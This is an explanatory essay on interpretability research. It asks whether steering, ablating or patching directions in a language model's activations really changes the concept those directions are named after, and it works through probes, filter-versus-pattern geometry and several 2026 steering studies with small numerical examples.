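# Do interventions on a language model's internal representations change the concept they are named after?

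## What would it mean for an intervention to change a concept?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. It computes long lists of numbers to get from the text to these probabilities. Training adjusts the network until its predictions are good, but nobody assigns the numbers a meaning, so researchers have to find out afterwards what they track. Much of this research, known as interpretability, concerns concepts that people already have a word for, such as whether a review is favourable, whether a statement is true or whether a noun is plural. Once researchers have found numbers that rise and fall with such a concept, they often change those numbers while the model runs and observe the output. This change is called an intervention.

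*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, reports that fairly simple interventions can influence sentiment, refusals, truthfulness and sycophancy in a model's answers. It also warns that such an edit may suppress a visible symptom without changing the computation behind it. Suppose a researcher edits a number labelled "sentiment" and the model's review of a film becomes friendlier. The model may now be processing the film as a good one, or it may just be producing friendlier words.

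### Activations, directions and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one token position. In a large model, it has thousands of entries. Each layer adds its output to a running sum at that position, called the residual stream, and later layers take this sum as input. Anything a researcher adds to the stream at a middle layer can therefore affect every later layer and the final step, which turns the sum into scores for the next token.

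*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) splits the model into two parts. The upstream part turns an input s into an activation h(s), and the downstream part turns h(s) into the output. An intervention replaces h(s) without changing either part.

A direction is a unit vector v in activation space. The projection of an activation h on v is the dot product p_h = v·h, which measures how far h lies along v. When p_h rises and falls with a concept, researchers take v to stand for that concept.

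A concept can correspond to a direction in a network's activations rather than to a single neuron. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small, hand-built network in which two neurons together represent whether two faces show the same expression. The inputs are 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. One neuron computes the first face minus the second, the other computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. One neuron alone isn't enough to tell whether the faces match, because a zero could also mean that they differ the other way round. But the sum of the two neurons is 0 when the faces match and 1 when they differ, so the concept lies along the diagonal between the neurons. Networks that learn from data tend to spread concepts across neurons in a similar way. For one network trained on a task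 of this kind, Geiger and colleagues report that no grouping of neurons matched the expected variables, but a rotation of the hidden layer (in effect, a choice of new directions as axes) revealed them.

Some concepts may not be represented by a single direction. The same paper points to small recurrent networks that store symbols in a clearly non-linear code, and to language models with features that need more than one dimension.

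The simplest way to find a direction for a concept is to subtract the average activation when the concept is absent from the average when it is present. This is called the mean difference. If activations average (4, 1) for favourable reviews and (−2, 1) for unfavourable ones, the difference is (6, 0), and scaling it to length one gives v = (1, 0). Another method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations to predict the concept from new ones. A linear probe also gives a direction, though not necessarily the same one.

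A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions without a concept chosen in advance. It rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few of these directions. Each dictionary entry, called a feature, has a direction d and a strength f(h) that depends on the activation. The label is added afterward, usually by a person or another language model that reads the texts on which the feature is strong.

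### Four ways to edit an activation

An intervention pauses a model partway through its computation, replaces some of its internal values and lets the rest of the computation run. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced a method for learning which direction to edit, gives a small example. A network receives the inputs 0 and 1, computes a first hidden value of −0.34 and outputs −1.2, which counts as "false". Changing only that hidden value to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which counts as "true".

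Edits along a direction work the same way, except that they change the activation's projection onto that direction instead of a single neuron's value. For example, if the activation is h = (3, 1) and the direction is v = (1, 0), the projection is p_h = 3.

| Edit | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Additive steering, with strength a = 2 | h + a·v | (5, 1) |
| Directional ablation | h − (v·h)v | (0, 1) |
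| Interchange along a direction, with p_source = −2 | h + (p_source − p_h)v | (−2, 1) |
| Clamping an SAE feature to c = 0, with d = v and f(h) = 2.5 | h + (c − f(h))d | (0.5, 1) |

Additive steering shifts every activation by the same amount, while directional ablation subtracts however much of v each activation contained. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines an interchange intervention, or activation patching, as running the model on a source input and recording a value, then running it on a base input and replacing the value computed there with the recorded one. When the intervention is limited to a single direction, it replaces only the projection onto that direction. If the source activation is (−2, 4), its −2 replaces the base activation's 3, and its 4 is not used.

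In the last row of the table, clamping the feature to zero leaves a projection of 0.5 on d rather than zero. The autoencoder's encoder computes the feature's strength, which need not equal the activation's projection on d. Here the encoder gives 2.5, while the projection is 3.

Ablation and interchange set the projection to a value that does not depend on what was there before, while steering adds to the existing value. If we start from an unfavourable review at (−3, 1) instead, ablation still gives (0, 1) and interchange still gives (−2, 1), but adding 2v gives (−1, 1), which is still on the unfavourable side. So knowing that a model was steered towards positive sentiment is not enough to tell what sentiment the activation ended up with. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same distinction, listing clamping, patching and zeroing among the edits that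 fix a value, and steering and scaling among those that do not. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses the older terms from causal modelling, where a hard intervention sets a variable and a soft one alters the rule that computes it.

### Readable, used and labelled

Suppose the downstream part of a model computes its output from only the second number of the activation. The first number might still track the sentiment of every review perfectly, and a probe would find it. But all four edits in the table change only the first number, so none of them would change the output.

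Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, treat this as correlation without causation, where a classifier may predict a property from activations even though the model does not use that property. Neuroscience has the same problem. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that information in a brain area, even in a format that is easy to decode, may not deserve to be called a representation if no other part of the system receives it, since it then has no role in producing behaviour.

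People choose the label for a direction. A mean-difference vector is labelled according to how someone sorted the texts. If the favourable reviews in the sample were also longer, or mostly about comedies, "length" or "comedy" would fit the same vector as well as "sentiment" does. The model might use that direction heavily, and editing it might have large effects, even if the direction had nothing to do with sentiment.

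Harding's criteria for representation in language models deal with the first two of these matters, reading and use, and then add a demand of their own. A pattern of activations represents a property, on this account, if it meets the following conditions:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property of a given input.

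Harding offers these as building blocks that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept, not as a strict definition, and pairs each with a test.

A successful probe shows that the activations h carry information about a property Z. The mutual information between them is I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), the uncertainty about Z before the activations are known minus the uncertainty that remains after. A probe's expected loss is never less than this remaining uncertainty. If singular and plural are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about grammatical number.

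Testing whether a model uses the information in h(s) about a property requires an intervention. The researcher edits h(s) so that it carries less information about the property, leaves it otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse. But how much information h(s) carries depends on how it is decoded, and nobody knows how the downstream part of the model decodes number or sentiment. Harding therefore treats probes as stand-ins for the downstream part and asks that the edit make every plausible successful probe less certain. An edit that affects only one probe may leave the information in a form that the model can still use.

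The output must also get worse in the expected way. In an example Harding credits to a referee, a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1% before the edit. If ablating grammatical number brings them to 50% each, that is evidence that the model used number. If the model instead shifts to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, the output has changed a great deal, but the verb still agrees with a singular subject.

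The test for misrepresentation runs in the opposite direction. In Harding's toy case, a language model wrongly classes "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher would push the activation towards "noun", leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the model gives "grammatical" a higher probability.

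*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that this last criterion does not belong in a list for diagnosing representations, because misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the criterion redundant for its own purposes. It still seems worth keeping for interventions, because an edit that sets a concept to a new value usually creates a deliberate misrepresentation. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, two faces are both smiling, and the researcher sets the variable for "same expression" to 0. The output then becomes what it would be if the expressions differed, which is wrong for these faces. If no activation could misrepresent its input, it would be hard to say what such an edit had changed.

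*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding's account loses generality by tying representation to a particular task. The account does seem to be limited in this way, but the restriction is useful for experiments. Evidence that an edit changes sentiment as the model uses it to rate films does not show that the edit also changes sentiment as the model uses it to answer a complaint.

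### Fat-handed interventions

The demand that an edit leave everything else alone is older than language models. It is central to the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which X causes Y if the right sort of change to X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causation and Manipulability* uses a placebo to show why the change must be of the right sort. An experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing, and they recover because someone is treating them. Changing whether patients take the drug changes whether they recover, but not through any action of the drug itself.

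Woodward's conditions rule such cases out. The intervention alone must determine the value of X. Neither the intervention nor anything that causes it may affect Y except through X. The intervention must also leave the other causes of Y unchanged, apart from those on the path from X to Y. An intervention that changes more than its target is called "fat-handed".

Here X is the model's internal value for sentiment and Y is its output. Additive steering does not meet the first condition, since the final projection still depends on the input. Bypasses and other causes are a more serious problem. An edit to sentiment can change a second concept even though every edit in the table left the second number at 1, because the two concepts' directions need not be at right angles. Suppose the model reads formality along w = (0.6, 0.8). The original activation (3, 1) has a formality of 2.6, which becomes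 3.8 after steering, 0.8 after ablation, and −0.4 after the interchange. The interchange was aimed at sentiment, but it has also turned a formal text into an informal one.

Harding gives a linguistic example of the same danger. BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave" in "The man with the children [MASK] at us". A researcher who thinks the model relies on grammatical number removes that information from its representations and predicts that the two forms will become about equally likely. They do, but the edit has also scrambled the information about which word depends on which, without the researcher knowing. That alone could explain the result, so the successful prediction doesn't support the researcher's hypothesis.

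In that example, one activation carries several kinds of information. Correlation between concepts is a different source of confusion, which *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) isolates with a toy vocabulary. The verb "walk" occurs only in the plural, with probability 0.3, and "go" only in the singular form "goes", with probability 0.7. The activation has one axis for number and one for the choice of verb. Erasing the number axis completely still leaves 0.88 bits of information about number in the verb axis. A researcher who insisted on reducing this to zero would have to erase the verb as well, which would make the edit fat-handed. Guerner and colleagues avoid this by measuring information as if the two axes varied independently, which correctly identifies the number axis as the one to erase.

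### Four conditions for a faithful intervention

A faithful intervention, as a working definition, meets these conditions:

1. The direction carries the concept that its label names.
2. The edit is complete: it moves the concept all the way to the intended value, whether that is the opposite value or no value at all.
3. The edit is selective: it leaves other concepts unchanged.
4. The effect on the output runs through the computation that normally reads the concept.

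The first three closely resemble criteria in the literature. Guerner and colleagues require an ideal concept subspace to contain all the information about the concept and nothing else, so that removing the subspace removes the concept and leaves everything else intact. Canby and colleagues define scores for completeness and selectivity. In practice, an edit will meet both only to a degree. Harding requires only that predictions about other properties stay approximately the same, because any change to an activation is likely to disturb them a little.

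The fourth condition is Woodward's ban on bypasses, applied inside the network. It is separate from the others because an edit can put the right value in the right place and still change the model's behaviour through the wrong pathway. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how an activation unlike any that ordinary inputs produce can switch on a hidden pathway, and the resulting behaviour can appear to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

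An edit can fall far short of changing a concept and still look successful. Suppose a researcher wants a sentiment direction. Her favourable examples are reviews cut off just before the word "great", and her unfavourable examples are bad reviews cut off at various points. She subtracts the mean activation of the second set from that of the first to get a vector v. Adding a multiple of v to the residual stream makes the model much more likely to write "great". When she tries this on "The plot made no sense, the jokes fell flat, and the film was a", the next word changes from "disappointment" to "great", and a scoring program that counts positive words records a shift towards positive sentiment.

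The vector v represents the expectation of one word, "great". If we cut the favourable reviews before "wonderful" instead, their projections on v are no higher than those of the bad reviews, so the label is wrong. The edit also leaves the sentiment unchanged. A separate sentiment probe on the edited activation still gives "unfavourable", and if the model continues writing, the sentence ends "a great disappointment". Nor is the edit selective, since it also affects sentences that have nothing to do with films. Applied to "The patient was in", it produces "great pain", which changes how severe the pain is. The effect doesn't depend on the layers that combine the senseless plot with the flat jokes, or on any other layer in between, because the added vector stays in the residual stream until the last step, where it directly raises the score of "great".

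## Why can a direction that detects a concept fail to control it?

The vector behind "great" changed the output but did not represent the concept it was named after. Conversely, adding a direction to the activations can change little, or change the wrong thing, even when the direction tracks its concept almost perfectly.

Researchers first suspected the probe, because a flexible probe can learn a task from its training examples with little help from the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) therefore proposes training a second probe of the same kind on the same activations, but with arbitrary labels. The first probe's selectivity is its accuracy minus the second's. If selectivity is low, the first probe's accuracy may come from its own capacity.

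In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), this check changed the conclusion. Nadaf trained a probe, a small neural network, to name an object's typical colour from a language model's activations, and allowed it ten guesses. Depending on the language model, the probe succeeded on 82% to 88% of objects it had not seen in training. When Nadaf shuffled the colours among the objects, the same kind of probe scored 88% to 99%. There are few common colour words, so a probe can score well by listing the same ten every time, whatever the activations are.

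*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends control tasks to avoid mistaking readable information for information the model uses, but high selectivity shows only that the information is readable. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander and colleagues (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and found that the models encoded linguistic properties the task did not need.

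### Filters and patterns

Even when a model uses a concept, the best direction for detecting it can be a poor one for changing it. The explanation comes from brain imaging, where *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2014) distinguished a filter from a pattern. A filter is the weights that a linear classifier puts on the measurements. A pattern is the way the measurements change when the thing of interest changes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) applies this distinction to language models.

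Call the mean difference Δμ, and let Σ be the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much the coordinates vary, and vary together, among texts of the same class. If both classes form bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance, the best linear detector is

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Texts without the concept average (0, 0) and texts with it average (1, 0), so Δμ = (1, 0). The second coordinate alone carries no information about the concept. Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Then Σ⁻¹Δμ is (1, −0.8) divided by 0.36, so the best detector points along (1, −0.8), about 39° away from the mean difference.

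The negative weight on the second coordinate cancels noise. For example, a text without the concept might have the activation (0.9, 1). The first coordinate is high, as it would be if the concept were present, but the second is high too, so noise has probably raised both. The detector's score is 0.9 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.1, close to the average of 0 for texts without the concept and far from the average of 1 for texts with it.

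Cancelling the noise reduces the standard deviation of the scores within each class from 1 to 0.6, while the class averages stay 1 apart. This raises the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it (0.5 is chance). The table compares the two directions, each scaled to length one.

| Direction | AUROC as a detector | Change in first coordinate when added | Change in second coordinate when added |
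|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1 | 0 |
| Best detector, (0.78, −0.62) | 0.88 | 0.78 | −0.62 |

When used as an edit, the detector also shifts activations along a coordinate where the classes do not differ. Adding (1, −0.8) to an activation at (0, 0) moves it to (1, −0.8), but activations from texts that have the concept are centred on (1, 0). Adding the mean difference moves the activation exactly to that centre. We can also recover the pattern's direction from the filter, because multiplying (1, −0.8) by Σ gives (0.36, 0), which points along the mean difference.

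This does not prove that the mean difference is always the better direction for steering, because that depends on what the later layers compute. If they use only the first coordinate, a push of length one along the mean difference changes their input by 1, and the same push along the detector changes it by 0.78. But the later layers might combine the coordinates exactly as the detector does, since that would reduce the noise in their input too. Then the push along the detector would have the larger effect, 1.28 compared with 1. We can't tell from the activation statistics which case holds, so we have to steer the model and measure its behaviour.

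The probe's own score does not show whether the model's behaviour changed. Adding (1, −0.8) raises the detector's score by 1² + 0.8² = 1.64, more than the whole distance between the classes, whatever the model then does. *RAPTOR* (2026), which proposes a new way to train probes, counts a push towards a concept as a success if the probe's probability for the concept ends at 0.9999 or above. It reports nearly perfect success, although some cases needed strengths of up to 249, compared with medians between about 4 and 12. Adding enough of any linear probe's direction will raise that probe's score past such a threshold, so these figures are not evidence of changed behaviour.

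### Between the detector and the mean difference

The first studies to measure behaviour compared two fixed directions. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that the difference between the mean representations of true and false statements could steer a model better than a trained probe's direction. Such a comparison shows which of the two works better, but another direction might work better than both.

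Sadeghi and Becker tested a series of directions running from one to the other:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

Here I is the identity matrix, so λI adds λ to the variance of every coordinate, which makes the correlations matter less. In the two-coordinate example, the direction becomes (1, −0.8/(1 + λ)). At λ = 0 it is the best detector, at λ = 1 it is (1, −0.4), and at λ = 10 it is only about 4° from the mean difference. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and the researchers had fewer texts than coordinates, so their Σ had no inverse and λ had to be above zero. They express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate, because the raw values differ greatly between models.

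A stronger push usually changes the target more, but it also has larger side effects. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared the directions' steering effects at strengths that caused equally small side effects. They measured side effects by how much each push changed the model's next-token probabilities on 200 unrelated sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

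The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, all trained to follow instructions. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-probability gap between a true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, the researchers gave the model the start of a restaurant or shop review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the change in the odds of words like "great" against words like "terrible".

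In all six combinations of model and concept, detection worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98. At the mean difference, the AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering was strongest at much larger values of λ, between 10τ and 316τ. Repeating the comparison at ten depths in each model gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best range for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best range for detection was, though the two ranges overlapped in four of those 59. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer towards true answers at all.

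How much worse a detector's direction steers than the mean difference depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect at an equal side effect. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference. A detector's direction can therefore be usable for steering even when it is in the wrong part of the series.

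Sadeghi and Becker also tested the explanation from filters and patterns. They predicted the whole steering curve by assuming that behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. The detector's cosine with the mean difference was 0.25 to 0.46, so only that fraction of a push along the detector should have had an effect. Within the budget, this push could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as one along the mean difference, which was too little to make up the loss. The predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 or higher in all six cases. But in Llama and Qwen, intermediate directions steered sentiment more strongly than predicted, so some of the push at right angles to the mean difference must have mattered too.

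The best direction for steering is much less stable than the split. In the main experiment, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. The researchers read sentiment from up to 120 words of a review but steered on a prompt containing its first 24 words. When they used the same short text for both, the gain vanished in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ also became a poor control for sentiment in that setup, with 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect. For truthfulness, no intermediate direction clearly beat the mean difference in the main setting, but some did at other layers, or when the researchers rotated the activation towards the direction instead of adding to it. These results don't support recommending a single value of λ.

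The curves only partly show how a push affects the model's behaviour. A push can change the gap between two answers without changing which one the model gives, and two pushes that disturb unrelated sentences equally may disturb the task itself by different amounts.

Detection also usually survived better than steering when the researchers transferred directions from one model to another, using a linear map fitted on neutral text. A transferred detector kept 81% to 91% of the receiving model's above-chance AUROC. A transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the detector kept in 11 of 12 cases. These cases share three models, so they aren't independent, and the maps fitted the concept texts poorly, which may account for part of the loss.

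### Invented places and code fences

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme gap in Gemma 2-2B, a small model from Google. When asked about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, the model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated questions about invented things from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000. The difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of question also separated them perfectly. When the researchers added this difference to the model's activations during generation, the model declined to answer less often and made up more answers.

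They then measured the angle between a direction for detecting invented things and one for declining to answer, both built from the model's output matrix. This matrix holds one vector for each token, and adding a token's vector to the final activation raises that token's score. The detection direction is the average vector of cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and "There", minus the average for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". The declining direction promotes words like "No" and "cannot" over words like "Yes" and "The". The cosine between the two is 0.12, an angle of about 83°. The mean difference from the activations has a cosine of −0.06 with the declining direction. Two unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about ±0.02.

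The hand-picked words make the cosine of 0.12 hard to interpret. Both directions promote "I" and count against "The", which raises the cosine, but they have "It" on opposite sides, which lowers the cosine. Different words could give a different value. Galeone and colleagues found cosines between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families, which is evidence that the result isn't an accident of one vocabulary, but they used the same kind of word lists each time.

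Adding the hand-picked detection direction still gave some control. It cut made-up answers from about 70% to about 40% without making the model decline any of 50 real questions. In a smaller test on 20 invented things, the model declined 60% of the questions with no edit, 85% with the detection direction, and 80% with the part of the declining direction at right angles to the detection direction. The last two results differ by only one question, so the test gives no reason to think that the declining direction was the better control, even though the two directions are 83° apart.

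In the paper's contrasting case, output format, one direction both detects and controls the concept. When asked for JSON, a format for structured data, the model always wrapped it in the markers that set off a block of code. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output vector for the marker from the one for an opening brace. The resulting direction distinguished wrapped from unwrapped output, and adding it in the last layers removed the wrapping on every query. None of 100 random directions did so.

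But a detector built separately from the activations on wrapped and clean output was also almost at right angles to that vector. The cosine between the detector and the direction that controls behaviour was therefore near chance both for format, where steering worked perfectly, and for invented things, where it worked partially. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. Llama-3.2-1B's cosine was 0.20, similar to Gemma's, but the model declined every question about an invented thing without any steering, which also supports this conclusion. The researchers suggest testing instead whether the steering direction also works as a detector. Its AUROC was close to 1 for format and about 0.7 for invented things. They tested only these two behaviours, mostly with 20 to 55 questions per condition, in models of at most 9 billion parameters.

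Sadeghi and Becker got a better result in a related experiment with a plain mean difference. They sorted 4,000 factual questions by whether any of the model's six answers was correct, and steered towards the "no correct answer" group. The share of "I don't know" and similar replies rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model had given varying wrong answers, but by only 2 to 5 points where it had kept repeating the same wrong answer.

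How the questions were labelled probably explains much of the contrast with Galeone and colleagues' result. For 68% to 92% of the questions in the "no correct answer" group, the model already said it did not know, so the mean difference captured abstaining. Galeone and colleagues sorted their questions by whether the thing asked about existed, and their model often answered confidently either way. There is no particular reason to expect the mean difference between those groups to point towards declining to answer.

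In two other studies from 2026, researchers could detect a behaviour but could not control it by steering along a single direction. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, steered seven models along a direction for hallucination at six strengths and did not correct any wrong trivia answers. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, could predict from a model's activations whether it would ignore, correct or follow an error planted in its written reasoning. Steering along single directions failed to switch this behaviour across 11,556 generations, but a set of eight directions switched it in about a quarter of the cases of one type.

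The 0% trivia result is weaker evidence than it seems. The probes' best AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.73, and the researchers steered at only one token position in one layer. Besides, answering a trivia question correctly requires a specific fact, which steering away from "hallucination" does not supply.

### Steering where the answer cannot be read

Nadaf expected to find more cases in which a model's activations contain an answer that steering cannot bring out, but mostly found the opposite.

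The study uses function vectors, each of which represents a task as the difference between two average activations. To compute the vector for naming capitals, Nadaf averaged the activations at the last token of prompts with worked examples, then subtracted the same average for prompts without examples. Adding this vector to a new prompt without examples should make the model name the capital of the country the prompt mentions. Nadaf did this for 12 tasks, including antonyms, plurals, Spanish translation and the first letter of a word, in six models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B).

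Nadaf used the logit lens to check whether the answer was readable without steering. This method applies the model's final step directly to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the layers in between, to get a ranking of next tokens. It needs no training, so it can't learn the task, whereas a probe might. Nadaf counted a task as decodable if the right token was among the top ten for more than 10% of the inputs at the best layer. Steering counted as successful if it gave the right answer more than 10% of the time at the best layer and strength.

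| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens does not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

Only three of the 72 combinations of task and model were decodable but not steerable, all of them in Mistral models. Ten were steerable but not decodable. In one of the largest gaps, the function vector for capitals gave 88% accuracy when added at layer 4 of the base version of Llama, while the logit lens gave the right token for at most 5.6% of countries. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama, the figures were 96% and 4.7%.

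Nadaf then tried stronger decoders. The logit lens may fail in middle layers because the activations there have a different scale or offset from those at the end. A correction for this, fitted separately at each layer, made the answer decodable in only 1 of 14 cases where steering had worked but decoding had failed (the main table lists 10 such cases). A small neural network with a control task, the same kind of probe as in the colour example, recovered the answer in 5 of the 10. In the other 5, steering worked but no decoder found the answer.

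The function vectors are also hard to read. When Nadaf passed them through the model's final step, even vectors with over 90% steering accuracy gave mostly meaningless word fragments. So, unlike the vector for "great", they do not directly raise the score of the desired word. Adding them worked best in early layers, often more than 20 layers before an answer became readable. Nadaf concludes that they encode an instruction, such as "give the capital", which the later layers carry out.

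Those layers seem to behave differently in different models. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, adding the vector for object colours raised the logit lens's success rate from 1.2% to 91.8%, so the answer became readable before the output. In Llama and Gemma, on the tasks that were steerable but not decodable, steering barely changed the logit lens's readings. Nadaf suggests that the vectors in these cases alter how the model routes information, but did not test this directly.

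The figure of 3 in 72 is less impressive than it looks, because steering failed in only four combinations and three of those were decodable. These three cases also contradict the paper's statement that steering matched or beat the logit lens on every task in every model. The steering test was also less strict for most tasks: Nadaf counted steering as successful if the right answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the logit lens had to rank the right token at a single position. This difference may partly explain the size of the gaps.

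### Same activations, different questions

Nadaf and Galeone's group decoded different kinds of information, so their seemingly opposite conclusions don't necessarily conflict. Nadaf used decoders to look for the answer, "Paris", in a model that had not received the function vector, which carries the task. Nadaf did not test whether a probe could detect the task. It probably could, because the average activations with and without worked examples differ along the function vector by construction. Steering without decodability therefore means that an instruction can work before its result can be decoded, not that a steerable concept can leave no trace in the activations.

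The decoders also detect different information. A trained probe can use any difference between two sets of activations, including one that the later layers ignore, and Galeone and colleagues found a difference of this kind with their probe. The logit lens finds only information that is already in the form of the output, so there is no reason to expect it to show that difference as an answer. When the logit lens does find the right token, the model is often close to producing it anyway, so steering will fail on few such tasks.

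Whether steering works also depends on the task. Nadaf's models could already do much of what the vectors were meant to make them do. Across tasks, their accuracy without steering or examples correlated with their steering accuracy at 0.72 to 0.87. A function vector can therefore trigger a computation the model already has. To stop Gemma from inventing a capital for Norlandia, steering it towards "this place does not exist" would have to make it decline to answer, and the model's connection between the two may be weak.

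*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that mean-difference steering had no effect on five families of factual concepts at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. A non-linear probe could detect all five there, but a measure similar to the logit lens could not. The paper's explanation is that steering works when the concept is already aligned with the output. Even with the distinctions above, this conflicts with Nadaf's ten cases, which do not meet that condition. The explanation assumes that the added vector reaches the output roughly unchanged and adds directly to the token scores. That is a fair approximation when the later layers do little with the vector, but not for a function vector added at layer 4, whose effect comes from what the next 28 layers do with it.

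## What decides how much a push along a direction changes the output?

When a push is small, we can calculate how the later layers transform the added vector. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) uses this calculation to split the push's effect on the output into three factors. Two of them can shrink almost to zero and one can turn negative, so a direction that works in one sentence may have almost no effect in another, or the opposite effect.

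### From a push to a probability

A model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Shafran and Geva measure how strongly an output expresses a concept by adding up the probabilities of a list of words that express it, which for refusal would include "cannot" and "won't". The indicator r has rᵢ = 1 if token i is on the list and rᵢ = 0 if it isn't.

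Adding a small vector v to an activation h changes the logits by approximately Jv. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, holds the derivative of every logit with respect to every coordinate of h. It combines the effects of all the remaining layers and changes with the input.

Because the probabilities must add up to one, a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. If token i has probability pᵢ, the change is approximately

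Δpᵢ = pᵢ((Jv)ᵢ − m),

where m is the average logit change, with each token weighted by its probability. Adding up the changes for the concept words gives

Σ rᵢΔpᵢ = Σ pᵢrᵢ(Jv)ᵢ − (Σ pᵢrᵢ)(Σ pᵢ(Jv)ᵢ).

The right-hand side is the mean of a product minus the product of the means. That is the covariance between r and Jv when we draw tokens with probabilities p. Any covariance equals the two standard deviations multiplied by the correlation, so

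change in concept probability ≈ SD(Jv) × SD(r) × Corr(r, Jv).

Shafran and Geva call SD(Jv) the capacity. A push that raised every logit by the same amount would have a capacity of zero, because it would not change any probabilities. SD(r) is the concept's responsiveness. If the concept words have a total probability of P, it equals √(P(1 − P)), which is largest when P is one half and close to zero when P is near zero or one. The correlation is the alignment, which is positive when the push favours the concept words over the other likely words.

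### Three possible next words

Suppose a model can continue "The film was" only with "bad", "good" or "long". The concept word is "good", so r = (0, 1, 0), and a push changes the three logits by Jv = (−1, 1, 0). If the probabilities are p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the average logit change is −0.6 + 0.3 = −0.3. The logit of "good" rises by 1, which is 1.3 more than the average, so its probability rises at a rate of 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.39 per unit of push. Multiplying the three factors gives the same result, 0.90 × 0.458 × 0.946 = 0.39.

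If the model is almost certain to continue with "bad", the same logit changes have much less effect. The table shows this case in its second row and then a different push in two contexts.

| Probabilities of "bad", "good", "long" | Logit changes | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Effect per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −1, 1, 0 | 0.900 | 0.458 | 0.946 | 0.39 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | −1, 1, 0 | 0.222 | 0.099 | 0.894 | 0.02 |
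| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.671 | 0.458 | −0.488 | −0.15 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.671 | 0.458 | 0.488 | 0.15 |

In the second row, capacity falls along with responsiveness, even though the logit changes are the same. Both are spreads under the same probabilities, and almost all of the probability in that row is on one word. The factors are therefore not independent. In real text too, Shafran and Geva found that high capacity rarely occurred with low responsiveness.

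In both of the last two rows, the push raises the logit of "good" by 1, and the later layers process the push in exactly the same way. But "good" loses probability when "bad" is the most likely word, because the logit of "bad" rises by 2, and gains probability when "long" is the most likely word.

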